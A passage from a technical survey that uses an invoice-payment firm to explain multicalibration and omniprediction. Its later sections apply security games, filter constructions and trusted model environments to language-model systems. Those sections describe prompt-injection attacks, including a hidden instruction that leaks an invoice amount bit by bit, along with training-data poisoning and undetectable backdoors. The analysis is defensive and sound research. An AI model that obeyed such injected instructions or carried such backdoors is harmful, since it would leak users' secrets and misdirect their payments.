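Each level allows all the tests of the previous level. Queries add power because the board can choose them after seeing the file. If the board must choose all its questions beforehand and can keep only a short summary of the answers, sample access with a suitably enlarged class of tests is as strong as query access. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in American courts, should be able to query the program and not only inspect its past predictions.

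The firm's payment code has sample access if it uses only the current invoice's score, and oracle access if it also alters the invoice and gets a new score.

### Accuracy and calibration within groups

The two lower levels correspond to conditions from research on fair prediction. Take a collection of groups of invoices, which may overlap. A predictor is *multiaccurate* if its average prediction in each group is close to the real average:

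for every group S: |E[o* | i ∈ S] − E[p̃(i) | i ∈ S]| ≤ α.

A predictor is *calibrated* if, among the cases to which it gives the score v, a share v has outcome 1. It is *multicalibrated* if this also holds inside each group:

for every group S and score v: |E[o* | i ∈ S, p̃(i) = v] − v| ≤ α.

The formal definition leaves out scores that are very rare within a group, since no reasonable amount of data could check them.

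Suppose the firm uses a cheap reader that misreads 360 of a month's 10,000 invoices, and the predictor gives each reading a score of 2% or 10%.

| Supplier | Score | Invoices | Predicted errors | Real errors | Real error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 2% | 6,000 | 120 | 60 | 1% |
| Known | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 160 | 16% |
| New | 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 100 | 5% |
| New | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 4% |

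This predictor is calibrated overall. Of the 8,000 readings with a score of 2%, 160 are wrong, and of the 2,000 with a score of 10%, 200 are wrong. It is also multiaccurate, with 220 predicted and 220 real errors for known suppliers and 140 of each for new ones. But it is not calibrated within either group. For new suppliers, the readings with the lower score are even slightly riskier. (A predictor that gave every reading 3.6% would also be calibrated overall, but it would not be multiaccurate, because the real rates are 3.1% for known suppliers and 4.7% for new ones.)

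A test without access to the scores can output 1 when the supplier is new and the reading is wrong. It does so for 1.4% of invoices with either real or simulated outcomes, so it does not distinguish between them. A test with sample access can also require a score of 2%. It then outputs 1 for 1% of invoices with real outcomes and 0.4% with simulated ones, an advantage of 0.6 percentage points. This equals the calibration error of 3 percentage points multiplied by the 20% of invoices it affects.

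The general proof uses the same multiplication. Every group gives a test of this kind, and every test defines groups, namely the invoices on which it outputs 1 for a given outcome and score. Dwork and colleagues use this to show that no-access indistinguishability is equivalent to multiaccuracy, and sample-access indistinguishability to multicalibration, with some loss in the error bounds. The loss is large for small groups. To keep the average prediction within 1 percentage point of the truth in a group with 1% of the invoices, ε must be 0.01%.

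### Learning by correction

The learning algorithm looks for a test that succeeds and uses it to correct the predictor.

1. Start by predicting 1/2 for every invoice.
2. Estimate each test's advantage Δ, the probability of output 1 with real outcomes minus that with simulated ones.
3. If no Δ is above ε or below −ε, stop.
4. Otherwise take a test that succeeds and let d(i) = T(i, 1) − T(i, 0), which is 0 wherever the outcome makes no difference to the test. Add (Δ/2) · d(i) to each prediction, cut the result off at 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

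In the example, one test outputs 1 if the supplier is new, the score is below 6% and the reading is wrong. Its Δ is 0.6%, so the first correction raises the score of these 2,000 invoices from 2% to 2.3%. Each further correction closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the real 5%. After 18 corrections, the score is about 4.5% and the test's advantage is below 0.1%.

The process stops because every correction brings the predictor closer to p*, even though nobody knows p*. Let Φ = E[(p*(i) − p̃(i))²]. A short calculation gives Δ = E[(p*(i) − p̃(i)) · d(i)], so a correction lowers Φ by at least

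2 · (Δ/2) · Δ − (Δ/2)² = ¾Δ² > ¾ε².

Cutting predictions off at 0 and 1 never increases Φ, since p* lies between them. Φ is at most 1/4 at the start, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 3,333 for ε = 1%. This limit does not depend on how complicated the real pattern of errors is.

The labelled data are a larger expense. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the real side of N tests to within ε, with confidence 1 − β, takes

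ln(2N/β) / (2ε²)

labelled invoices. For 1,000 tests, ε = 1% and 95% confidence, this is about 53,000, and for a million tests it is only about 88,000. (The simulated side needs no labels.) But each correction depends on the data used so far, so the simplest safe method draws a new sample for every round. The total then grows as 1/ε⁴, and in the worst case here it exceeds 100 million. Techniques for reusing data safely reduce this, and a firm that starts from a good predictor should need far fewer rounds. It can also train the predictor in any way it likes and run the tests once, at the end, on a fresh sample.

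The amount of computation depends much more on the number of tests, because the simple algorithm tries every test in each round. Searching a large class for a successful test is in general as hard as *agnostic learning*, which means finding a nearly best rule in a class without assuming that any rule fits the data well. Agnostic learning is hard for many classes, but where an efficient learning algorithm exists, the search can use it.

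The size of the finished predictor depends on how much access the tests have to it. If each test is a circuit with s gates, a predictor with O(s/ε²) gates suffices for sample access. With oracle access, each correction contains a test, which contains a copy of the previous predictor for each of its q queries, so the bound becomes s · q^O(1/ε²). With code access, the size can grow doubly exponentially in 1/ε².

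Some of this growth is probably unavoidable. Dwork and colleagues assume that counting cliques (sets of points in a network that are all connected to each other) gets much harder as the cliques get larger. They build a case in which a fast test uses the predictor's outputs for small cliques to check its prediction about slightly larger ones. To pass a chain of such tests, the predictor must solve the hardest counting problem, although no single test could solve it alone.

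### Computing the expected loss in advance

What the system designer gains follows from treating the rest of the system as a test. Let k(i, p̃(i)) be the decision that the code makes, and let ℓ(i, o, k) be the resulting loss, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Define a test that outputs 1 with probability ℓ(i, o, k). Its probability of outputting 1 is then exactly the expected loss, so if this test is in the class,

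|E[ℓ(i, o*, k)] − E[ℓ(i, õ, k)]| ≤ ε.

The second expectation equals the average of p̃(i) · ℓ(i, 1, k) + (1 − p̃(i)) · ℓ(i, 0, k), which the designer can compute from unlabelled invoices. If losses can be as large as L euros instead of 1, the error is at most ε · L per invoice.

Suppose a clerk's check costs €5 and finds every error, and a wrong payment costs €100. The code should then check readings with a score above 5%. With the scores in the table, it checks 2,000 invoices and pays 8,000 without a check. The predicted monthly cost is €26,000 (160 wrong payments × €100 + 2,000 checks × €5), and the real cost is the same. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* that calibration is enough to make such a forecast accurate if the loss depends only on the outcome and the decision, and if the code picks the best decision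 for each score.

Now suppose a wrong payment to a new supplier costs €200, because the firm cannot deduct it from the next invoice. The threshold for new suppliers falls to 2.5%, so the code's decisions stay the same. The predicted cost is €30,000, but the real cost is €36,000. The two differ because this loss depends on the group as well as the score, and the predictor is not calibrated within groups. If the class had included the corresponding test with ε = 0.1%, the predicted cost would have been within €2,000 of the real cost.

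Scores equal to the real rates in the table would also lead to better decisions. The code would check every invoice from a new supplier and the 1,000 risky invoices from known suppliers, and the real cost would fall to €26,000.

### One predictor for many losses

The firm may not know its costs when it trains the predictor, or may change them later. An *omnipredictor* is a single predictor that supports good decisions for every loss in a family. Let k_ℓ(v) be the best decision for loss ℓ if the outcome is 1 with probability v, and let H be a class of alternative decision rules. The requirement is

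for every loss ℓ in the family: E[ℓ(o*, k_ℓ(p̃(i)))] ≤ min over h in H of E[ℓ(o*, h(i))] + ε.

Gopalan and colleagues derive this from indistinguishability. Suppose that, for every loss in the family, the expected loss under simulated outcomes is within ε of the expected loss under real outcomes, both for the predictor's own decisions and for every rule in H. The argument then has three steps.

1. The real loss of the predictor's decisions is at most their simulated loss plus ε.
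2. In the simulated world p̃ is the true probability, so no rule h has a lower simulated loss.
3. The simulated loss of h is at most its real loss plus ε.

The predictor's decisions are therefore within 2ε of the best rule in H. The first step follows from calibration, and the third follows from multiaccuracy for functions built from the losses and H. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), the original construction for convex losses relied on multicalibration, which takes more computation to achieve.

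Even calibration is demanding, since checking it at a given score takes many labelled cases with that score, as *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) points out. To choose between paying and checking, the firm only needs predicted and real errors to agree on each side of the threshold. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) uses threshold tests of this kind for general losses. If scores can take only 100 values, there are only 101 different thresholds to test, whatever costs the firm later chooses.

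A firm that already has a rough confidence score can use an old algorithm called *Pool Adjacent Violators*, which sorts cases by score and merges neighbours until the observed error rate never falls as the score rises. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves that the result is an omnipredictor compared with every monotone adjustment of the original score. *Panprediction* (2025) extends omniprediction to losses on overlapping subgroups, and *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) extends it to outcomes with more than two values.

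However, a predictor that leads to good decisions can still give inaccurate forecasts. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor for convex losses of bounded steepness can be wrong even about the overall average. Suppose half the outcomes are 1, in a pattern that no rule in H can detect. Predicting 1/2 everywhere is then as good as any rule in H. Changing the prediction to 1 wherever the outcome is 1, and leaving it at 1/2 elsewhere, can only improve the decisions, but it raises the average prediction to 75% while the real average is 50%. The example is artificial, because anyone who could compute this predictor could also predict perfectly. Still, omniprediction alone is not enough for a designer who wants to compute losses in advance.

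The stronger condition in Gopalan and colleagues' paper, *loss outcome indistinguishability*, does support forecasts. It requires the difference in loss between each rule h and the predictor's decisions to be nearly the same for real and simulated outcomes. Casacuberta and colleagues show that it implies a form of both calibration and multiaccuracy if H contains a decision whose loss does not depend on the outcome. Sending every invoice to a clerk for €5 is such a decision. It costs the same for real and simulated outcomes, so the loss of the predictor's own decisions must also be nearly the same for both.

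### Generated outcomes

Predicting a yes-or-no outcome is enough to decide whether to check an invoice, but the firm may also want a distribution over possible amounts, for example to estimate how much money its wrong payments involve. *Defensive Generation* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for learning outcome-indistinguishable models of numbers, categories and vectors. Earlier methods handled only binary outcomes or had to go through the tests one by one.

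*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines a similar standard for text. A test of limited size receives the beginning of a document from the training distribution, followed by k tokens, and must be unable to detect whether those tokens come from the same distribution or from the language model. If a model trained on clerks' transcripts met this standard perfectly, it would still reproduce the clerks' mistakes, because the standard compares the model's output with its training text, not with the invoice.

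A firm could also compare two models, such as its current reader and a cheaper copy. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) defines when an adversary cannot tell a copy from the original, but only for a stated distribution of prompts, number of queries, computing budget and class of adversaries.

### Where the guarantee stops

The firm must choose the class of tests before it trains or certifies the predictor. If it later adds a rule that treats scanned invoices differently, the new system may be a test outside the class, in which case the error in its forecast loss has no guaranteed bound. New information about invoices has the same effect. Dwork and colleagues suggest continuing from the old predictor with a larger class, and the argument about Φ again limits the number of corrections.

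The guarantee also holds only on average over invoices from D, so a reading that is certainly wrong can still have a score of 2% if such cases are too rare or too hard to identify for any test in the class to detect.

Since the average covers one invoice at a time, it gives the expected loss for a month but not the chance that the month's loss exceeds a budget. Checking that chance requires a test that receives all 10,000 invoices together. Dwork and colleagues show that, for suitable classes of tests with oracle access, an error of at most ε/m on single cases guarantees an error of at most ε on m independent cases. For ε = 1% over a month, the firm would need an error of at most 0.0001% per invoice, which is far smaller than it could establish with labelled data.

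Decisions that change outcomes need a different model. Suppose the predictor estimates whether a supplier will return an overpayment, and the firm sends a reminder if a return seems unlikely. The reminder makes a return more likely, so the original prediction looks wrong. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) replace p̃(i) with p̃(i, a), the probability of the outcome if the firm takes action a. They prove that omnipredictors exist in this setting for any family of bounded losses, including losses that reward opposite outcomes. To learn one with their method, the firm needs data from a period when it chose at random which suppliers to remind.

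Kim and Perdomo assume that the firm's decisions do not affect which cases arrive. Their predictors can also handle outside changes in the mix of cases, if these match one of a set of reweightings chosen in advance. But Kim and Perdomo exclude *strategic classification*, in which people change their inputs to get a better decision. For example, a supplier who notices that the code pays invoices with familiar layouts without a check can copy one of those layouts, and the predictor's low score for that layout is then unreliable for his invoice.

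## Security games for systems built on language models

A supplier who copies a familiar layout to get an invoice paid is an attacker. Cryptographers usually use a *security game* to state what an attacker can achieve. The game gives the attacker a fixed list of powers, and the system is secure if no efficient attacker wins with more than a stated probability. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025), a work on compiling cryptographic code, uses a general form of this definition in which the attacker sends queries, a referee answers them, and the attacker wins if the record of queries and answers meets the winning condition.

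A simulation proof compares the real system with an ideal one, so it rules out every attack that the ideal system prevents, including attacks nobody thought of. A game-based proof rules out only attacks that meet the game's stated winning condition, but it needs neither an ideal functionality nor a simulator.

An attacker can win some games by luck. The main example in *Game Hopping in Lean* (2026) includes the chosen-plaintext game for encryption, in which the attacker submits two messages, receives the encryption of one, and has to work out which was encrypted. Guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's *advantage* is the amount by which its probability of winning exceeds one half.

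### Deciding who has won

In the game for the firm's security goal, a supplier submits invoices and wins if money reaches an account that the firm has not vetted. The referee needs only the list of vetted accounts to decide whether the supplier has won. In the game for the correctness goal, the supplier wins if the model misreads an invoice. This is harder to judge because the referee would need the predicate φ, which nobody can program.

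One solution is a narrower winning condition. *AgentSecBench* (2026) defines three games, for injected instructions, for leaks between customers and for tampered tool outputs. In the first, the referee generates a random marker, and the attacker adds text to a document asking the model to print it. The attacker wins if the marker appears in the output. A model will almost never print a long random string by chance, so a program can score the game. But the game tests only one request, and a model that ignores it may still follow one to change the payee. The model also loses if it quotes the marker in a warning to the user, even though it hasn't followed the attacker's request.

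Another way is to compare the agent with a reference system. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) puts the same monitor around both and defines security, roughly, by whether the agent's actions can distinguish secrets that the reference keeps indistinguishable. This needs no φ, but the result depends on the reference. In one of the paper's examples, the reference accepts a guess at a secret and replies whether it is right, while an injected instruction makes the agent send the secret itself. The definition allows this because a user who tried every guess would also learn the secret from the reference.

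### The AIOracle

Microsoft's *Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026), which contains the paper by Villa, Durak, Kohno and colleagues, keeps φ as the winning condition, although this means that no referee can run the game. The attacker's chance of winning is still a definite number, and a proof can bound it without computing φ.

An *AIOracle* can be a classifier, a chatbot or an agent, and despite the name its answers may be wrong. It consists of 2r + 1 algorithms, two for each of r training rounds and one for use:

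- GENERATE_DATA selects a training corpus from *source*, an idealised collection of all existing data.
- LEARN uses the corpus to update the model.
- INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result.

The rounds can represent pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For an agent, the result is a program to run. In the payment system, the prompt is the firm's instruction to return the payee and amount, the context is the invoice, and the result is the reading. The predicate φ takes all three as inputs and can combine several requirements, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

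Villa and colleagues also put confidentiality into φ, so an answer that reveals another supplier's prices is unacceptable. They do this because they see a conflict between usefulness and security under a common privacy game. In that game, the attacker chooses all the training data except one item, offers two candidates for the last place, and guesses from the trained model which one was used. The paper proves that if no attacker guesses right with probability above ½ + ε, a classifier trained on n pictures of cats and dogs is right with probability at most ½ + nε. The proof swaps the labels one picture at a time. Each swap changes the probability of any given answer by at most 2ε, but after n swaps every label is reversed, so the model must call cats dogs as often as it used to call them cats.

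The conflict exists only if ε is small compared with 1/n. With 10,000 pictures, an ε of 0.001% limits accuracy to 60%, but an ε of 0.01% gives a limit of 150%, which has no effect because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

### Completeness and advantage

The paper's standard for behaviour without an attacker is *completeness*. An AIOracle is p-complete if

for every efficient program B: Pr[φ(prompt, context, result) = 1] ≥ p.

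B can read the source and chooses the prompt and the context, but it does not see the trained model. The probability includes the randomness of training.

B may also be a program that always prints the same hostile invoice, so accuracy on one benchmark, averaged over training runs, gives only an upper limit on p, not an estimate. For example, if the model reads 99.9% of ordinary invoices correctly but a certain hidden sentence makes every trained version return the wrong payee, then p = 0.

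The security game gives the attacker more to work with:

1. In each training round, an attacker with the power *inject_learn* may replace the corpus. With *see_model*, he also sees the model as it develops.
2. After training, *see_model* lets him inspect the final model, and *black_box* lets him query it.
3. He chooses a prompt and, with *inject_infer*, also a context.
4. INFER produces a result. He wins if φ fails, unless a second predicate ψ classes the win as trivial.

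The second predicate, ψ, covers attackers who corrupt the training. In the paper's example, the attacker trains the model to output that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can. Villa and colleagues do not give a general rule for ψ, so a guarantee against poisoned training data is incomplete until someone writes one. ψ does not apply to a supplier who only sends invoices, because he never touches the training.

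The attacker's advantage is his chance of winning beyond the failure rate that completeness already allows:

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p).

The AIOracle is ε-secure against a given set of powers if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε.

Suppose there are 1,000 invoice layouts, and each training run produces a model that always misreads 20 of them, chosen at random. A program that cannot see the model can do no better than pick a layout at random, which wins 2% of the time, so p is 98%. An attacker who sees the model and finds one of the 20 layouts wins every time, so the attacker's advantage is 98%. A firm that uses a model with public weights must assume that suppliers can do this.

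ε means little without p. In the earlier example of the hidden sentence, p = 0, so the baseline 1 − p is 100% and no attacker can have a positive advantage. The model therefore counts as perfectly secure under the definition, although one known sentence defeats it. For this reason, the firm should check 1 − p + ε, which bounds the attacker's total chance of winning. The example also shows that completeness covers more than honest use. An attacker whose only power is *inject_infer* is in the same position as B, so ordinary prompt injection, without access to the model, already counts against p.

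### One model proposes and another decides

Villa and colleagues use these definitions to analyse a *dual construction*. A "creative" AIOracle proposes a result, and a "boring" one accepts or rejects it. The system returns the result if it is accepted and an empty result otherwise.

The requirement φ splits into two parts, φ₁ and φ₂. The proposer only has to satisfy φ₂, while the filter has to check whether the proposal satisfies φ₁. For example, if the firm's reader is responsible for the payee and the filter for the amount, the reader can misread amounts often, as long as the filter detects the errors.

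The theorem says that if both parts are complete and secure for their own tasks, the whole is complete and secure for φ. The proof sketch turns any attacker against the whole into one attacker against each part. If the filter is p₁-complete and the proposer p₂-complete, the union bound gives

1 − p ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂), so p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

For an attacker, with security bounds ε₁ and ε₂, it gives

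Pr[attacker wins] ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + ε₁ + ε₂.

Neither step needs to compute φ.

With p₁ = 99.9% and p₂ = 99%, the pair is at least 98.9% complete. If ε₁ = 0.5% and ε₂ = 2%, an attacker wins with probability at most 3.6%. This bound covers a single attempt at the end of the game. Over 28 separate attempts, the union bound exceeds 100%. A supplier who finds one invoice that works can also send it again.

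The bound is never better than that of the weaker part. Dividing the work helps because the proposer no longer has to meet φ₁. If both models check the same thing, the second check does not improve the theorem's bound, and shared errors would limit any improvement anyway. The filter receives the same context as the proposer, so a hostile invoice can contain instructions for both.

### What happens after a refusal

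The proof has a gap when the filter correctly rejects a reading. Suppose the reader gets the payee right but always misreads the amount on one layout, and the filter rejects the reading every time. Both parts have done their tasks. If they do so on all other inputs too, p₁ = p₂ = 1 and the theorem gives p = 1. But the system returns an empty result for every invoice with this layout, so the true p is 0 if φ counts an empty result as a failure.

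The proof sketch assumes that whenever the whole system fails, one of its parts has failed. This is true only if a correct refusal counts as acceptable, which the theorem does not state. The firm can repair the argument by letting φ accept every refusal by the whole system, while φ₂ still requires the reader to propose something. The whole system then fails only when it accepts a proposal with a wrong payee or amount, and the bound p₁ + p₂ − 1 holds.

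After this repair, the theorem bounds wrong payments but does not guarantee usefulness, since a system that refuses every invoice satisfies φ. To bound refusals, the firm needs a third number, the rate at which the reader proposes wrong amounts. If that rate is 2% on ordinary invoices and the filter misjudges 0.1% of proposals, at most 2.1% of ordinary invoices go to a clerk.

Microsoft's executive summary discusses a related requirement for agents that write code. The filter should prove, as a verification tool would, that the code obeys a set of rules, and the proposer must cooperate by writing code that the filter can analyse. A sound verifier never accepts code that violates the formal rules, but it may reject harmless code that it cannot analyse, so an uncooperative proposer makes the system useless but not unsafe.

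### Whether the filter's guarantee covers the proposer's outputs

When the firm put a matcher behind its reader, the matcher's test results were valid only for the kind of names used in the test. A filter has the same problem, because it receives whatever the proposer produces. The completeness definition solves this in theory by covering every efficient program that supplies inputs, including one that trains a reader from the source, runs it on an invoice and passes the reading to the filter. Because the definition covers so many programs, no test can establish p₁.

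A firm that has only test results can instead test the filter on the actual reader's outputs, as with the matcher. The union bound then applies to ordinary invoices, but not to invoices an attacker chooses.

The proof also assumes that the proposer's training does not depend on the filter. In the construction, neither the proposer's learning algorithm nor B receives the filter's model. If a vendor trains the reader until the filter accepts its readings, the reader may learn to exploit the filter's mistakes. The filter's completeness does not cover this case, so the firm would need the filter's security bound, with the reader's training treated as an attacker that can query the filter.

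### Can a good enough filter exist?

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones. Villa and colleagues reply that the result about outputs requires a standard of harm that depends on something the filter cannot detect, and that such a case contradicts their definition of completeness.

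The reply shows that the two results are consistent, but it does not remove the difficulty. The theorem about the dual construction assumes a complete filter, so where no such filter exists, the theorem is still true but applies to nothing. The definitions also allow a separation between filter and standard. Since nobody can implement φ, the filter cannot apply Villa and colleagues' own standard either. They cite the impossibility result as a reason the filter may have to be about as complex as the proposer.

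A better answer for the payment system is that the output result concerns a model and a standard of harm that fit each other, whereas the firm fixes its standard in advance and a clerk can easily apply it. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their result is more worrying for outputs whose consequences are hard to judge. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

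### What a defence would have to know

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, break the question of whether an agent's action is acceptable into smaller ones. They define five *oracle functions*, which return the information that a perfect defence would need:

- H_p extracts the objective from the user's prompt.
- H_Tr determines whether the agent's actions so far serve that objective.
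- H_a determines whether the next action serves it.
- I identifies which inputs acted as instructions for that action.
- L traces each input to its source.

They compare these functions to ideal functionalities, since both specify a task without claiming that anyone can carry it out perfectly. An action is secure if it meets four conditions:

1. The objective is permitted, and the actions so far serve it.
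2. The action itself serves the objective, so H_a = 1.
3. Every instruction behind the action comes from an authenticated source, *or* H_a = 1.
4. Every flow of information is one that the permissions allow.

The third condition is redundant, because the second already requires H_a = 1. This conflicts with one of the paper's examples. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and text on a recipe website tells it to use a particular payment method. The purchase is secure under Siu and colleagues' formula, but they say it is a violation even though it serves the user's objective, because only the user may choose the payment method.

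The exception is meant to let an agent follow a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F. A workable rule would have to distinguish an oven temperature from the choice of a payment method. For example, the system could keep a list of choices that only authenticated sources may make and not apply the exception to them. The firm needs such a rule for bank accounts because paying an invoice into the account printed on it appears to serve the objective.

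Even without an implementation, the five functions help identify what a defence leaves out. A filter that searches documents for text resembling instructions does not compute I, because it cannot determine whether the text caused the agent's action. It may block a harmless recipe and miss an attack in unusual wording. Information-flow defences replace part of L with ordinary code that tracks sources. Benchmark designers can also use the functions to decide what to record for each case, including who has authority, what the objective is and which flows are permitted. Many current benchmarks clear the agent's memory between tasks, so they cannot detect an agent that learns a password in one session and misuses it in another.

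Siu and colleagues find some support for their classification in AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of prompt injection attacks. Two defences that they regard as approximations of H_a reduced the success of targeted attacks by 86% and 88%, while approximations of I or L reduced it by at most 28%. One of the two successful defences, a detector of injected text, also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 69.0% to 41.5%. The evidence is weak because elsewhere in the paper they classify such detectors under source authorisation instead of H_a.

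The framework does not provide a security theorem. Its four conditions come from an analysis of 87 papers on attacks and defences, and Siu and colleagues say they cannot prove that the conditions are sufficient. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and later open that folder to everyone. Each action on its own can serve the objective, but together they expose the file.

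The framework also does not specify how accurate an approximation has to be. Suppose models replace all five functions, with one judgement of the objective and four more at each step. A 30-step task then needs 121 judgements. If each is wrong with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 12.1%, by the union bound. An attacker who can influence what those models read may be able to cause errors much more often.

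## Using a learned model as the trusted third party

Cryptographers use the incorruptible party in an ideal functionality only as a standard for judging real protocols. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose building such a party. In their *Trusted Capable Model Environment*, a language model runs in a sealed environment, receives all the participants' secrets and returns only the answer they agreed to release.

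Their first example is Yao's millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. They agree on four things:

1. a model, such as Google's Gemma;
2. a prompt that tells the model to answer "first" if A is bigger than B and "second" otherwise;
3. a limit on inputs, which must be 32-bit integers;
4. a limit on outputs, which must be "first" or "second".

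Cryptographic protocols already solve this problem efficiently. The proposal is meant for tasks that are hard to write as a formula. For example, a regulator could learn, without reading a company's code, whether the company stores passwords unencrypted. Similarly, the firm and another customer might suspect a supplier of billing them both for the same delivery, but not want to show each other their prices. The two invoices may describe the goods in different words, but a model could compare them and output "same" or "different".

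Secure inference could do this without special hardware, but it is slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a protocol that takes about five minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters.

Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must be *stateless*, keeping nothing from one computation to the next. The flow of information must be explicit and fixed, and the parties must be able to verify the model, the prompt and the limits. The model must also be trustworthy and capable of the task. They imagine, for example, a chip with an open model built into it. The parties X-ray the chip and compare it with the blueprints, put it in a Faraday cage to stop signals escaping, and switch it off between uses to erase its memory.

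They say that all three conditions can only be partly met today, and that the resulting guarantees are heuristic and weaker than cryptographic ones. They consider one limit partly inherent. Human language is imprecise, so the parties may be unable to state the exact function the model should compute, and without that statement nobody can prove that its answers are correct. The firm has the same difficulty with its specification predicate φ.

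The environment can replace a trusted party only if four premises hold: the isolation works, the agreed model ran with the agreed prompt, the output reveals no more than the task requires, and the answer is correct. Each premise is supported by a different kind of evidence.

### Isolation and attestation

The closest existing equivalent of the imagined chip is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor. The hardware encrypts the area's memory and stops other software, including the operating system, from reading it.

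This protection is weaker against someone who can open the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets through a device inserted between the memory modules and their slots. Both exploit the deterministic memory encryption in current processors, which gives the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address until the key changes. A full fix requires new hardware. Guarded data centres make these attacks harder, but the guards work for the operator, so they offer no protection if the parties distrust the operator, as Duddu and He assume.

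Side channels such as timing and power consumption can also leak secrets. Shumailov and colleagues add that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, unlike protected CPUs, do not keep data in memory confidential, and that they have no mechanism for statelessness. Operators must therefore isolate the chips externally and switch them off and on between uses.

*Attestation* supports the premise that the agreed model and prompt ran. In its basic form, it has four steps.

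1. The verifier sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number.
2. The protected environment computes a hash of the program it is running.
3. It signs the hash and the nonce with a secret key that the hardware protects.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. The nonce rules out a copy of an old signature.

Duddu and He extend this to a chain of signatures:

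σ_model = Sign(Hash(weights), nonce),
σ_in = Sign(Hash(input), nonce),
σ_run = Sign(Hash(prompt, σ_in, σ_model, output), nonce).

The firm can then verify that the answer "same" came from the agreed weights and prompt and from the invoice it submitted. The other customer's invoice appears only as a hash.

Such hashes hide the private inputs only if there are too many possible inputs to guess, although Duddu and He write that the hashes reveal nothing about them. In the millionaires' example, the other party could hash all 4.3 billion possible integers and see which one matches. An invoice is just as exposed if the other side knows everything in it except the amount. Adding a secret random value to each input before hashing it would prevent this. Duddu and He mention this step for the hash tree that lets one signature cover many parties, but not for the input signatures.

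A verified hash of the weights is useful only if the parties know something about the model with that hash. For this reason, Shumailov and colleagues say that full attestation in practice requires open models and open-source infrastructure. For private code, they suggest having a public model inspect it and report whether it addresses the user's concerns. They call the result a soft guarantee because it depends on the public model's judgement.

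### How much an answer can reveal

The limit on outputs gives a bound on leakage that holds however the model behaves. Suppose the environment can release k different answers, and p is the attacker's chance of guessing a secret before seeing one. Afterwards, the attacker's best strategy assigns one guess g(y) to each answer y, so

Pr[correct guess] = Σ over y of Pr[secret = g(y) and answer = y] ≤ k · p.

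With q queries about the same secret, there are k^q possible sequences of answers, so the bound becomes k^q · p. Each answer therefore reveals at most log₂ k bits, or one bit if the only possible answers are "first" and "second".

If A is a random 32-bit integer, the chance of guessing it after q queries is at most 2^(q − 32). After ten queries the chance is below one in four million, but after 32 the bound reaches 1. An attacker can reach this bound with a binary search, submitting 2³¹ as B and then the midpoint of each remaining half. Every answer is correct, so even a perfectly honest third party would reveal A. The parties must therefore limit the number of queries as part of the task. A stateless model cannot count its own queries, so the counter must be in ordinary code outside it.

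In the double-billing case, the other customer could hide an instruction in its file telling the model to answer "same" if the firm's invoice exceeds €5,000. If the model follows it, the environment still releases only one bit, but that bit reveals whether the invoice exceeds €5,000. Twenty such answers can determine any amount up to €10,000 to the cent, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The output limit therefore restricts the amount of information that leaks without controlling which information it is. To show that each answer reveals only whether the deliveries match, the parties need to know that the model ignores such instructions.

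The count must include everything an attacker can observe. If the environment sometimes returns an error message, k is 3, and 21 queries could be enough to reveal a 32-bit integer. Response times add further possibilities. In another of Shumailov and colleagues' examples, a landlord receives a message only when a model finds severe damage in the day's camera recordings. The absence of a message also gives the landlord information, so a year of recordings could reveal up to 365 bits about the tenant.

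The bound is too loose to be useful for free text. An answer of 48 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry about 800 bits, which is more than enough to encode every number on an invoice.

### Whether the answer is right

Only tests support the premise that the model's answer is right. A statistical contract can bound the error rate on ordinary pairs of invoices, but each party chooses its own input and may want to mislead the model. Attestation makes this problem worse because it works best with open weights, and Shumailov and colleagues note that an attacker with the weights can search for misleading inputs offline.

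Shumailov and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on a classical task, checking whether a colouring of a graph uses three colours and never gives two connected points the same one. On a thousand random graphs with 5 to 25 points, the model was right in 35% of cases. It accepted only 14% of the correct colourings, and 83% of the colourings it accepted were correct. About 73% of all the colourings must therefore have been correct, so a program that always answered yes would have been right about twice as often as the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also found that it more often wrote correct code for the check, and running such code is the better approach for a task this precise.

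Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can carry hidden defects that no efficient black-box test finds. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has vetted the model for backdoors before use, so this result weakens the premise that the model's answer is right. Attestation doesn't detect such defects, because a defective model has a valid hash like any other. The bound on leakage from restricted outputs still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

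### The first implementation

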